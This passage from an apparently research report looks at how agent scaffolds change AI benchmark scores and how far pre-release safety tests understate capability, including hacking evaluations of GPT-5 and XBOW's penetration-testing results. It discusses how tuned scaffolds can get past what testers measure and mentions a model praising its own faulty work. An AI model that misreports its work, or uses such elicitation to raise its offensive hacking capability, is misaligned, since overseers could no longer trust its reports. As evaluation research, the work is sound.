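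*From Evidence to Action* (2026) is closer to a safety tester's situation. It compared Inspect with scaffolds associated with three Chinese model families, running each of 570 tool-use cases three times. DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better in its own scaffold than in Inspect, while GLM did 6.8 points worse in its own.

In two broader studies, the model explained more of the variation in results than the scaffold did. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs of agents on scientific tasks. Of the variation their statistical model could explain, the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the kind and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. IBM's Exgentic study covered five scaffolds, five models and six benchmarks. According to Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic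 Agents*, the choice of model explained more of the overall variation in that study than the choice of scaffold, though the scaffold still mattered for any given model.

### Why the shares of variation disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks, twice each, and found that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

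Both results can be right, because the share of variance due to the scaffold depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Suppose one scaffold scores 8 points higher than another with every model. The choice of scaffold then accounts for 80% of the variance in a comparison of two models that are 4 points apart, but 7% if the models are 30 points apart.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) and varied the scaffolds. The weakest scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long history.

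| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Ríos-García and colleagues did the reverse, comparing very different models on two similar scaffolds. The models included GPT-4o, from 2024, and the far stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scaffolds were ReAct and another simple tool-calling loop, so the choice of scaffold would be expected to explain little of the variation in results, as it did. Neither study can show how much scaffolds matter in general.

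Gundlach and colleagues found that knowing the scaffold improved predictions of success more than knowing the model did. They first predicted the log-odds of success from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which gave an adjusted R² of 0.519 (the share of variation explained, corrected for the number of variables). They then added either the identity of the model or that of the scaffold. But stronger models usually cost more, so the cost variable had probably already accounted for some of the models' contribution.

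A more serious limitation is that most of their comparisons use as the baseline one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python. This scaffold does badly on some tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from the same leaderboard in which GPT-5 solved 12% of a 50-task SWE-bench sample in the general scaffold and 46% in SWE-agent. Guo and colleagues list 65% for GPT-5 on all 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, also with medium reasoning. The two sets of tasks differ, but if a scaffold that short can reach 65%, most of the 34-point gap probably comes from a poor baseline.

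Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scaffold and model on SWE-bench leaderboard scores by treating each score as an overall average plus a scaffold effect plus a model effect. The fitted scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the fitted model effects 47.9, so the two were comparable in size. The formula matched the scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.989), but with ten scaffolds and seven models it has 16 adjustable numbers for only 20 scores, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so the range of scaffold effects also includes early scaffolds that later ones have replaced. Teams that worked harder may have had both better scaffolds and better-tuned models, so the fitted effects aren't causal estimates.

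A scaffold can handle so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its standard scaffold repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left these steps to the model and checked the submitted records against the correct ones, instead of marking mainly on format. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. With the original scaffold, even a far better new model would have shown almost no release jump.

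### Whether strong models depend less on the scaffold

If better models got less help from scaffolds, the overhang would shrink as AI improved. Starace had predicted that frontier models would show smaller gaps than mid-tier ones. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for each of the three Anthropic models, excluding attempts that hit the web-tool fault.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
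| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier questions | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Harder questions | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |

The prediction holds for the easier questions but fails for the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest Anthropic model, had the largest gap between scaffolds. A regression on all the data confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models, and most of the other models gained less from the elaborate scaffolds than Opus did. This is roughly what the arithmetic of long tasks suggests. In ReAct, Opus already answered 83% of the easier questions correctly, which left little room for improvement, while its accuracy on the harder ones was in the middle of the range.

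GPT-5.5 is also a frontier model, but its largest gap was 6 points, so strength alone doesn't explain the pattern. Haiku's large gap on the easier questions has a different cause from Opus's gap on the harder ones. Haiku's score fell to 23% in the scaffold that separates planning from execution, so its gap mainly reflects how badly that scaffold suited it.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Under one measure of success, models with higher average scores varied much less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). But when only full credit counted as success, the correlation was +0.16, which with ten models is indistinguishable from zero.

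In Guo and colleagues' SWE-bench results, the range of scores across scaffolds narrows with newer models. Excluding Anthropic's own scaffolds, it was 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.8 for Opus 4.5. But the number of scaffolds also fell, from six to three to two, and the range tends to be smaller when fewer scaffolds are compared. Existing results therefore don't support forecasting that the overhang will disappear as models improve.

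### Changes in rankings and in the tasks solved

When scaffolds help some models more than others, the order of the models can change. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the order of two models reversed in six of the nine possible comparisons. Three of those six depended on a lead of half a point, or one result out of 200, so the count exaggerates how firmly the order changed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that on 45 SWE-bench tasks, a DeepSeek model beat a MiniMax model in Codex but lost to it in OpenCode. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, Liu and colleagues found nine cases in which two scaffolds each appeared with the same two models. In six of them, the difference between the scaffolds varied significantly between the models, and in some of those six, the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for the other.

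Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far two scaffolds agree about the order of models. Let V be the variance between models that persists in every scaffold, and let W be the variance that comes from particular pairings of a model with a scaffold. With a large number of tasks, their "inter-scaffold reliability" approaches

V / (V + W)

The measure is 1 if every scaffold ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the order depends almost entirely on the scaffold. A version that also accounts for the limited number of tasks gave estimates for nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, ranging from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on an earlier version of CORE-Bench. The low estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because most benchmarks had results from only two or three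 scaffolds.

Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem, because W doesn't depend on the number of tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding scaffolds would help, because the advantages of particular pairings of model and scaffold would partly average out.

Hardy and colleagues couldn't tell whether models or scaffolds differed more in average performance, but they put an 84% probability on task-by-task differences being larger between scaffolds than between models. A scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing the total by much. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In *From Evidence to Action*, results for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, differed between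 its own scaffold and Inspect on 134 of 570 cases. Qwen solved 75 of these only in its own scaffold and 59 only in Inspect.

These disagreements could matter for safety even when the totals match. Qwen's own scaffold solved only 16 more cases (2.8 points), but a person who could try both scaffolds and recognise a success would solve 75 more cases than with Inspect alone (13 points).

Some of that gain, possibly a large part, would come from having two tries, since Liu and Han found that a rerun changes about as many outcomes as a new scaffold. Combining scaffolds also helps less on some benchmarks than on others. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every CORE-Bench task was solved by at least one scaffold. But on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found that leading agents mostly solve the same tasks. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, and together they solved 414.

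### Chance, budgets and tuning

The gap between the best and worst scaffold is misleading when there are few tasks, because chance alone produces a gap. Suppose several scaffolds are equally good and each gives a model a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The expected gap between the highest and lowest score is about 8 points with three scaffolds and about 13 with seven. In practice, chance should produce smaller gaps, because agents solve some tasks every time and others never, but the gap still grows with the number of scaffolds.

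On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.6's results in Claude Code and CORE-Agent differ by three tasks out of 39, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's 44-point difference between CORE-Agent and Codex is too large to be chance. The 95% intervals are 36% to 66% in CORE-Agent and 83% to 99% in Codex. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, and in one case by 23. Some of that variation may come from teams changing a scaffold between submissions, rather than from chance.

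Scaffolds also differ in how much computation they use. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the Meta-Harness scaffold and 62.9% in the leaner Terminus 2, but it read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt in Meta-Harness and 79,000 in Terminus 2. A tester who gave Terminus 2 a larger token budget, or several attempts, might close some of the gap. Rodionov changed a single instruction so that an agent would stop and report difficulties, after which a script restarted it. Average scores on maze games rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, but the agent also used more tokens, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the new instruction from that of the extra tokens.

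More computation doesn't always mean a higher score. In Starace's experiment, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on the harder questions while making 9 tool calls per attempt, against about 22 for ReAct, and producing less text. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a study in which scaffolds differed up to 40-fold in the tokens they used per solved task while success rates changed little.

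Developers may also fit a scaffold to a benchmark by seeing which tasks fail, adjusting prompts and time limits, and trying again. Some of the improvement may not carry over to other work. Meta-Harness automates this process. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), Meta-Harness improved an existing scaffold's results with all three models tested, but it had used feedback from the same tasks, so the paper warns against treating it as directly comparable to the other scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar caveat about the specialised scaffolds in their data.

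An overfitted scaffold exaggerates the overhang on dangerous tasks, because its advantage is specific to the benchmark. But someone who wants to break into a particular kind of network can specialise a scaffold by tuning it on practice networks of that kind, and the gain will be real for that purpose. If the scaffold is ready before the new model comes out, that gain counts towards the overhang at release.

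### Beating the tester's scaffold

The overhang counts only gains over the testers' best scaffold, so scores can vary widely between scaffolds without any overhang. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4's scores with three scaffolds spanned 44 points, with Codex the best and CORE-Agent the worst. A tester who already had Codex would have gained nothing from the other two, and the 44-point range would only mean that CORE-Agent suited the model badly.

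The next table recalculates some of the results above, assuming a tester used one plausible scaffold. It adds a result that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

| Model and benchmark | Assumed tester's scaffold | Best minus worst scaffold | Best minus tester's scaffold |
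| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, CORE-Bench | Codex | 43.6 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, CORE-Bench | Claude Code | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | Standard scaffold | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | Inspect's ReAct | 28 | 28 |
| DeepSeek, tool-use cases | Inspect | 4.4 | 4.4 |
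| GLM, tool-use cases | Inspect | 6.8 | 0 |

The last column is smaller than the gap between best and worst in four of the eight rows and equal to it in the other four. The 28-point difference on GAIA is the most worrying entry, because the lower-scoring scaffold was the default in widely available testing software rather than one built to be weak. It falls to 14 points if the faulty attempts count as failures. The 13.5-point difference on Terminal-Bench comes with almost ten times as much text to read and possibly some tuning to the benchmark. METR's comparison found no significant advantage for two commercial scaffolds, so it belongs at the low end.

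A developer can't assume that its own product is the best scaffold for its model. On SWE-bench Verified, Guo and colleagues found that developers' private scaffolds scored about 2 to 4 points above the best open-source ones for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. On Terminal-Bench, outside scaffolds did better than the developers' own products. Opus 4.6 had its lowest score, 58.0%, in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI but 80.2% in TongAgents, an outside scaffold. Outside teams may have tuned their entries to the benchmark more than Anthropic and Google tuned their general products, but the gaps are large enough that a developer would want to check whether its model does better in another scaffold.

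Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is an easy way to check whether a score depends heavily on the first. The choice of alternative matters when a tester is looking for a model's maximum performance, and the best scaffold for the previous model may not be the best for the new one. A tester who picked CORE-Agent because Opus 4.6 had solved every task with it would have measured 51% for GPT-5.4.

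## What happens when a new model is put into an existing scaffold

The best scaffold for one model can be a poor one for the next, so firms usually adapt the scaffold when they switch models. They change the model's name in the settings, adapt the interface, rerun their own tests, adjust the prompts and then release the updated product. Changing the name takes minutes, but the other steps can take weeks. Some firms get early access to the model and finish all the steps before it launches.

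### The steps of a replacement

A scaffold sends its prompts to a web address along with the name of a model, so connecting a new model may only require editing a line or two. The programmer and blogger Willison noted that Alibaba's launch announcement for its coding model Qwen3-Coder explained how to run it in the coding scaffolds Claude Code and Cline by changing the address. Sometimes swapping the model is enough to make a clear difference. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* reports that Cognition put a new Claude model into its agent Devin in late 2024 and its staff's use of Devin tripled.

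A new model can run without errors in an existing scaffold and still perform well below its ability. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list changed lines, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another. Either kind of model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and causes more mistakes, so the coding product Cursor gives each model the format from its training. The effect can be large. Sukhareva recounts that a developer tried to reproduce a small Qwen model's published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro and got about 28% when the model had only a command line. Adding a string-replacement tool raised the score to 50.7%.

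The connection also determines whether the model gets its earlier reasoning back. The Decoder reported that GPT-5's score on Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, rose from 73.9% to 78.2% after a switch from OpenAI's older interface to one that returns this reasoning. Cursor found that a later OpenAI coding model performed 30% worse when the reasoning was dropped, according to a summary by ZenML.

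To adapt to a new model, Cursor starts with the scaffold of the most similar existing model. Its engineers run internal tests to see where the new model gets confused, and colleagues use it for real work. The engineers keep changing the scaffold in response until they are satisfied. Some changes undo instructions that worked well for earlier models. For example, one Cursor prompt instructed models to be thorough in gathering information, but GPT-5 responded with repetitive searches, so Cursor softened the wording, as PromptHub describes.

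### Early access

Heule and Katz write that Cursor spends "weeks" customising its scaffold when it gets a model early. Cursor was an early tester of GPT-5, according to the newsletter Forward Future. Cognition had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 at least a few days before its release in September 2025, and offered a rebuilt Devin on release day. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, summarises why Cognition had to rebuild Devin: the model tracked how full its context was, summarised aggressively near the end, and wrote notes to files. Cognition reported that the new version was twice as fast and 12% better on its internal tests. Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so these figures don't show how much the rebuilding added. Cognition kept the old version available for customers who preferred it.

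Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes the same process for Opus 4.6. Four companies had the model days before its public release and wanted to know whether they could ship it at launch. Harvey, a legal AI company, ran the model on Harvey's own benchmark, where it scored 90.2%. Engineers at Shopify put it into planning loops they had already built around Claude.

Scaffold developers with early access to a model don't always finish fitting their scaffold to it before release. Cursor worked with OpenAI to fit its scaffold to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before offering the model to users. But in *GPT 5.1 Codex models*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that Codex models kept trying to read files with Python instead of calling the scaffold's tool. An OpenAI employee replied that the two companies were still working on the fit.

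Early access lets customers tune their scaffolds for a new model before launch, so the gains count towards the overhang at release. Without it, they would have only scaffolds tuned for older models on release day and would do most of the tuning later. Customers with early access also report what they find to the developer before the model ships, which gives the developer some warning. However, they test legal drafting and app building rather than dangerous abilities.

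A developer can also withdraw this access. The market research firm IDC (2026) reported that, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI would end Cursor's direct access to its models on November 12, 2026, and that Cursor would lose contractual access to future models.

### What carries over and what gets in the way

Much of a scaffold has little to do with any particular model. A program that checks whether code passes its tests, a sandbox, a search tool and a folder of notes about a company's database all work the same whichever model uses them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service built on this idea. The service keeps the log of past events and the sandbox separate from the loop that calls the model, so engineers can replace the loop without changing the other parts.

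The parts of a scaffold that go out of date are mostly those that developers added to make up for a weakness in the model. An engineer at Anthropic recorded what happened to such parts in a scaffold that builds whole applications from a short request.

| Part of the scaffold | Weakness it made up for | After a model upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting afresh with an empty context | Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early as its context filled | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
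| Splitting the build into "sprints" | Models lost the thread in long builds | Removed with Opus 4.6 |
| A planning agent | The model built too little from a short request | Kept |
| A separate checking agent | The model praised its own faulty work | Kept, but used at the end instead of after every sprint |

The scaffold was worth having with Opus 4.5. It cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but the single agent's game-making app produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, and the scaffold's version worked. The engineer first tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting many parts at once, but the simpler version couldn't match the original results, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered. The engineer then began removing one part at a time, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work.

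Other developers have made similar cuts. Cursor used to report code errors to the model after every edit, rewrite the model's requests when it asked for too few lines of a file, and limit how many tools it could call in a turn. Heule and Katz say most such guardrails are gone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case at the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, when every tool result went straight into its context, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results first.

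Forced task splitting is probably the most harmful leftover. Pan argues in *The Scaffolding Audit* that it keeps the old model's limits in place because the new model never gets to do the whole task at once. Suppose an old model completes a task 30% of the time in one go. A scaffold splits the task into six pieces, and the old model gets each piece right 95% of the time. Each of the five handoffs between pieces preserves everything important 97% of the time. A new model completes the whole task 90% of the time and each piece 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the scaffold raises the old model's success rate to about 63% but lowers the new model's to about 81%.

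| | Whole task | Six pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 30% | 63% |
| New model | 90% | 81% |

Splitting more than doubles the old model's success rate but lowers the new model's by 9 points. A customer who keeps the old scaffold therefore sees a gain of 18 points, while a tester who uses a plain loop sees a gain of 60 points. In this case, the pre-release tester finds more capability than the customer does.

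Something similar happened with Anthropic's Sonnet 5, though for a different reason. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026) reports tests by the security company Endor Labs on 200 coding tasks. Four Claude models tested earlier had produced working code more often in Cursor than in Claude Code, but Sonnet 5 did so on 63.1% of tasks in Cursor and 83.2% in Claude Code. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 would have lowered a user's success rate by 12 percentage points in Cursor and raised it by nearly 10 in Claude Code.

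The main cause was that more attempts ran out of time in Cursor, where 65 of the 200 first attempts hit the time limit, compared with 20 in Claude Code. On tasks completed in both, the model typically took 46 turns in Cursor and 32 in Claude Code. It also tended to start editing late in Cursor, so many of the interrupted attempts left no usable code. A longer limit might have closed much of the gap, but a customer who swapped models in a hurry would only have seen a worse product.

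### Thirty-five releases with one model

Scaffolds also change between model launches. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that OpenAI's Codex averaged 12 releases a week and the open-source OpenCode 18. If these releases steadily improved performance, a tester who kept using the same scaffold for a few months would miss more and more capability.

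One experiment tested a single model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold. The researchers ran the model on their own server so that nobody could update it during the experiment. In each release, the model attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per task, for 3,500 runs in all.

The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. The best result, 39%, came from some of the earliest releases, and the worst was 23%. Token use did show a trend, rising over 70% from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The starting prompt had grown by about 8%, and newer releases took 18% more turns. Since the scaffold sends the whole history again at each turn, the two increases compound.

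One release came out a day after its predecessor and used 52% more tokens to solve the same 26% of tasks. It included rewritten search tools and a change to how the scaffold presents tool results, and both changes had passed all the project's automatic checks. Another release more than doubled token use, but the success rate rose from 26% to 33%. Releases with a larger share of new features tended to solve more tasks.

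Some releases probably were better than others, but the early peak of 39% is weak evidence that the scaffold got worse. Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat the changes in score between releases as real because the two runs agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But disagreement on the other 12.3% gives each release's score a standard error of about 2.5 points. If all 35 releases were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst, compared with the 16 they observed.

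The flat trend may partly reflect the ten-minute limit, which is short for an agent that takes more turns and so may have hidden some gains in later releases. The fixed model is also fairly small, so it might not benefit from features that the scaffold's makers added with stronger models in mind. The study therefore gives testers some reassurance about using a slightly old scaffold with a model it already suits. It doesn't show how a new model would do in the latest release, because a test with one fixed model can't reveal how a scaffold's effect varies between models.

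### Training the model inside the scaffold

Developers can train a model to suit a scaffold, as well as adapting the scaffold to the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the model makes these attempts inside a particular scaffold, it also learns to use that scaffold's tools and to work with its way of shortening long histories.

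Several companies train their models to work in their own scaffolds. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on tasks meant to make it work better in Codex. Willison (2026) quotes a broader statement about OpenAI's coding models: "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness." According to another post by Willison, Cursor trained its own model, Composer, with access to the tools in its scaffold. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor fine-tuned the later Composer 2.5 the same way.

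Training a model together with its scaffold can shrink the overhang. The model learns skills that used to come from prompts and retries, so pre-release tests can detect them, particularly if the developer tests in the same scaffold. OpenAI, for example, ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex for its published Terminal-Bench result.

The gains may also be limited to the scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) took a model fine-tuned for SWE-agent and tested it on a different task, writing a missing function. The fine-tuned model beat the original inside SWE-agent but not without the scaffold, and both models did better without it than they had in SWE-agent with ten steps. If a large commercial model behaved like this, a developer testing in its own scaffold would see the full gain, while an outside evaluator using a neutral loop might see none.

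Gundlach and colleagues speculate that enough joint training could make outside scaffolds perform worse with each new model, which would strengthen companies that own both the model and the scaffold. The evidence so far is against strong lock-in. Anthropic's models did better in Cursor than in Claude Code in four of Compagna's five comparisons, and on Terminal-Bench, Claude Code scored lowest of the scaffolds listed for Opus 4.6.

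In the comparison described earlier, METR also found no significant advantage for the developers' scaffolds, although the companies had optimised them for their own models. Some of the models' habits in these scaffolds hindered their work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, and in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once stuck to a four-step plan after finding that its solution was poor. METR used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version specialised for Codex. It doubts that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller increase could still be sizeable.

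### Automated scaffold search

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave the job of tuning a scaffold to a coding agent. Their system repeats a short loop:

1. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, reads the code, scores and full logs of earlier scaffolds.
2. It writes one or more new scaffolds.
3. The system runs them on a set of practice tasks with the target model.
4. It saves the code, scores and logs for the next round.

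A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours. On a text-classification problem, the median scaffold reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent could read the logs, compared with 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. On Terminal-Bench with Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness beat Terminus 2 by 13.5 points, but it beat Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built scaffold that the search used as a starting point, by only 1.7. The search also used the same 89 tasks as the final test. In text classification, where Lee and colleagues kept the test data separate, the new scaffold beat the best hand-built one by 7.7 points on the kinds of data used in the search and by 2.9 points on nine new kinds.

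The researchers also tested whether a scaffold found with one model helps others, the question that matters most on release day. Using a small open model, they searched for a way to look up solved problems while working on olympiad mathematics. The method they found raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across that model and four others not used in the search. Simple keyword lookup already gave 3.4 of those points. None of the five models did worse, but the test covered small, fast models of roughly the same generation, so it can't show what a much stronger successor would gain.

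Later work has had mixed results. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports average scores on six benchmarks that are 10.9 points above a plain scaffold and 4.0 above Meta-Harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite another search method, AHE, that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench from 69.7% to 77.0%. But *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites a study that found limited gains on tasks kept out of the search. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) notes that the methods' results are hard to compare because each used its own starting scaffolds, budgets and scoring. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment in which the best scaffold did badly when paired with a model it didn't match.

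Like repeated sampling, these searches need an automatic grader, so they suit hacking tasks better than research plans. A customer can skip some of the search by letting the model build what it needs during the task, as Opus 4.6 did when it wrote its own filters on BrowseComp.

### Whether the overhang shrinks with each generation

One argument is that scaffolding should matter less for stronger models because they need less help. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* says the model often "requires less scaffolding than older models". Anthropic and Cursor have also removed parts of their scaffolds, which fits this argument. In Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, two models from 2026 differed by at most 8 points across three scaffolds, though that comparison included no older models.

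Yet some scaffold features help stronger models more. Anthropic gave three of its models the same compaction set-up on BrowseComp and varied the budget. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% at every budget, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84%. Sonnet is a smaller class of model than Opus, so part of the difference is due to size rather than generation. The pattern probably arises because compaction relies on the model to select what to keep, and the later models selected better. Starace's results on GAIA, where the strongest Anthropic model had the largest gap on harder questions, are also evidence against a general decline.

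The Anthropic engineer's experience with the checking agent suggests how both can be true. The checker helped when a task was slightly beyond what the model could do reliably alone, but wasted money on easier ones. Opus 4.6 could handle more tasks alone, but the checker still caught missing features in a music-production app. The engineer concluded that the range of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves.

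This fits the arithmetic of long tasks, in which the gain from a scaffold grows and then shrinks as models improve. For a particular dangerous task, the scaffold would then matter most for models near the capability threshold, when a developer most needs an accurate score.

With automated search and a good grader, a firm without early access may now be able to fit its scaffold to a new model in an afternoon, when it used to need days or weeks. A scaffold found this way didn't exist when the model came out, so it isn't strictly part of the overhang at release, but this makes little practical difference if customers can use it the same day.

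Testers can use the same tools as customers, and they get the model first. With a few days of access and an automatic grader, an evaluator could run the same search for better scaffolds that a customer would run on release day, and could even use the new model to write them. The overhang would then shrink to whatever customers gain from private tools, project knowledge and larger budgets. If testers keep their old scaffolds while customers search for better ones, the overhang will grow, even if each new model needs less help than the last.

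## Two release-day cases: XBOW with GPT-5 and Poetiq with Gemini 3

In the second half of 2025, two companies put newly released models into scaffolds they already had, and published results that looked much better than the developers' own. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a website, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Its platform did far better with OpenAI's GPT-5 than with any earlier model, although OpenAI had found GPT-5 no better at hacking than its predecessor. Poetiq, a startup, solved more puzzles with Google's Gemini 3 Pro than Google's enhanced version of Gemini 3 did. Only Poetiq's case includes a score for the same model on the same tasks without the scaffold, so only that case can be used to measure an overhang.

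### OpenAI's security tests of GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model on August 7, describes two kinds of hacking test. One used over 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, where a model proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden string. The other used five simulated networks, in which the model had to plan and carry out a whole operation. In both, the model worked on a Linux machine with standard security tools and a scaffold that ran its commands.

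OpenAI ran GPT-5 on each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. GPT-5's reasoning version did about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on the challenges, and neither completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its threshold for high cybersecurity risk, but warned that the challenge results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially.

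Other results in the same document suggest that OpenAI's comparison with o3 understated GPT-5. GPT-5 mini completed one of the networks in two of 30 attempts without hints, while the full model completed none. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the full model typically worked for a shorter time, so a scaffold that kept it going might have helped.

Pattern Labs, an outside security organisation, also tested GPT-5, using elicitation meant to maximise its performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs found it better than o3, which had failed several of the challenges that GPT-5 solved. Pattern Labs still judged that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

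### GPT-5 in XBOW's platform

Eight days after GPT-5's release, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported the results of switching XBOW's platform to the new model. In the platform, a coordinator directs a team of agents, each specialised in one class of vulnerability. The agents use tools that XBOW designed for language models, and separate programs called validators check each finding before XBOW reports it. XBOW's previous best results had come from a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

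| | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| Share of the other's findings repeated in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| False positives in one class of vulnerability | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also tested its agent on real websites. At a security conference the week before, it had run the agent live on targets from HackerOne, a company through which website owners invite outsiders to look for flaws. When XBOW repeated the run with GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The "doubling" in the title fits this result better than the benchmark result, where the pass rate rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level.

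A little of the gain may be false, because XBOW's validator wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's findings in another class of vulnerability. But de Moor and Ziegler call this fault occasional, so it can't explain a 24-point rise.

### Whether the platform revealed a hidden ability

De Moor and Ziegler conclude that their platform unlocked abilities that OpenAI's tests had missed. But the 24 points are a release jump, not an overhang, because XBOW's results don't include a score for GPT-5 on the same tasks in OpenAI's scaffold.

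XBOW's business is testing web applications, while OpenAI's challenges also covered cryptography, reverse engineering and other skills. If GPT-5 had improved mainly at attacking websites, OpenAI's simple scaffold might have shown the same jump on XBOW's tasks. In that case, OpenAI would have missed the jump because of the tasks it chose, and a better scaffold wouldn't have helped.

Another difference is that OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with the Sonnet and Gemini mixture. XBOW had found o3 disappointing, so o3 presumably scored no more than 55% on XBOW's platform. If so, GPT-5 led o3 by at least 24 points there, compared with about zero in OpenAI's tests.

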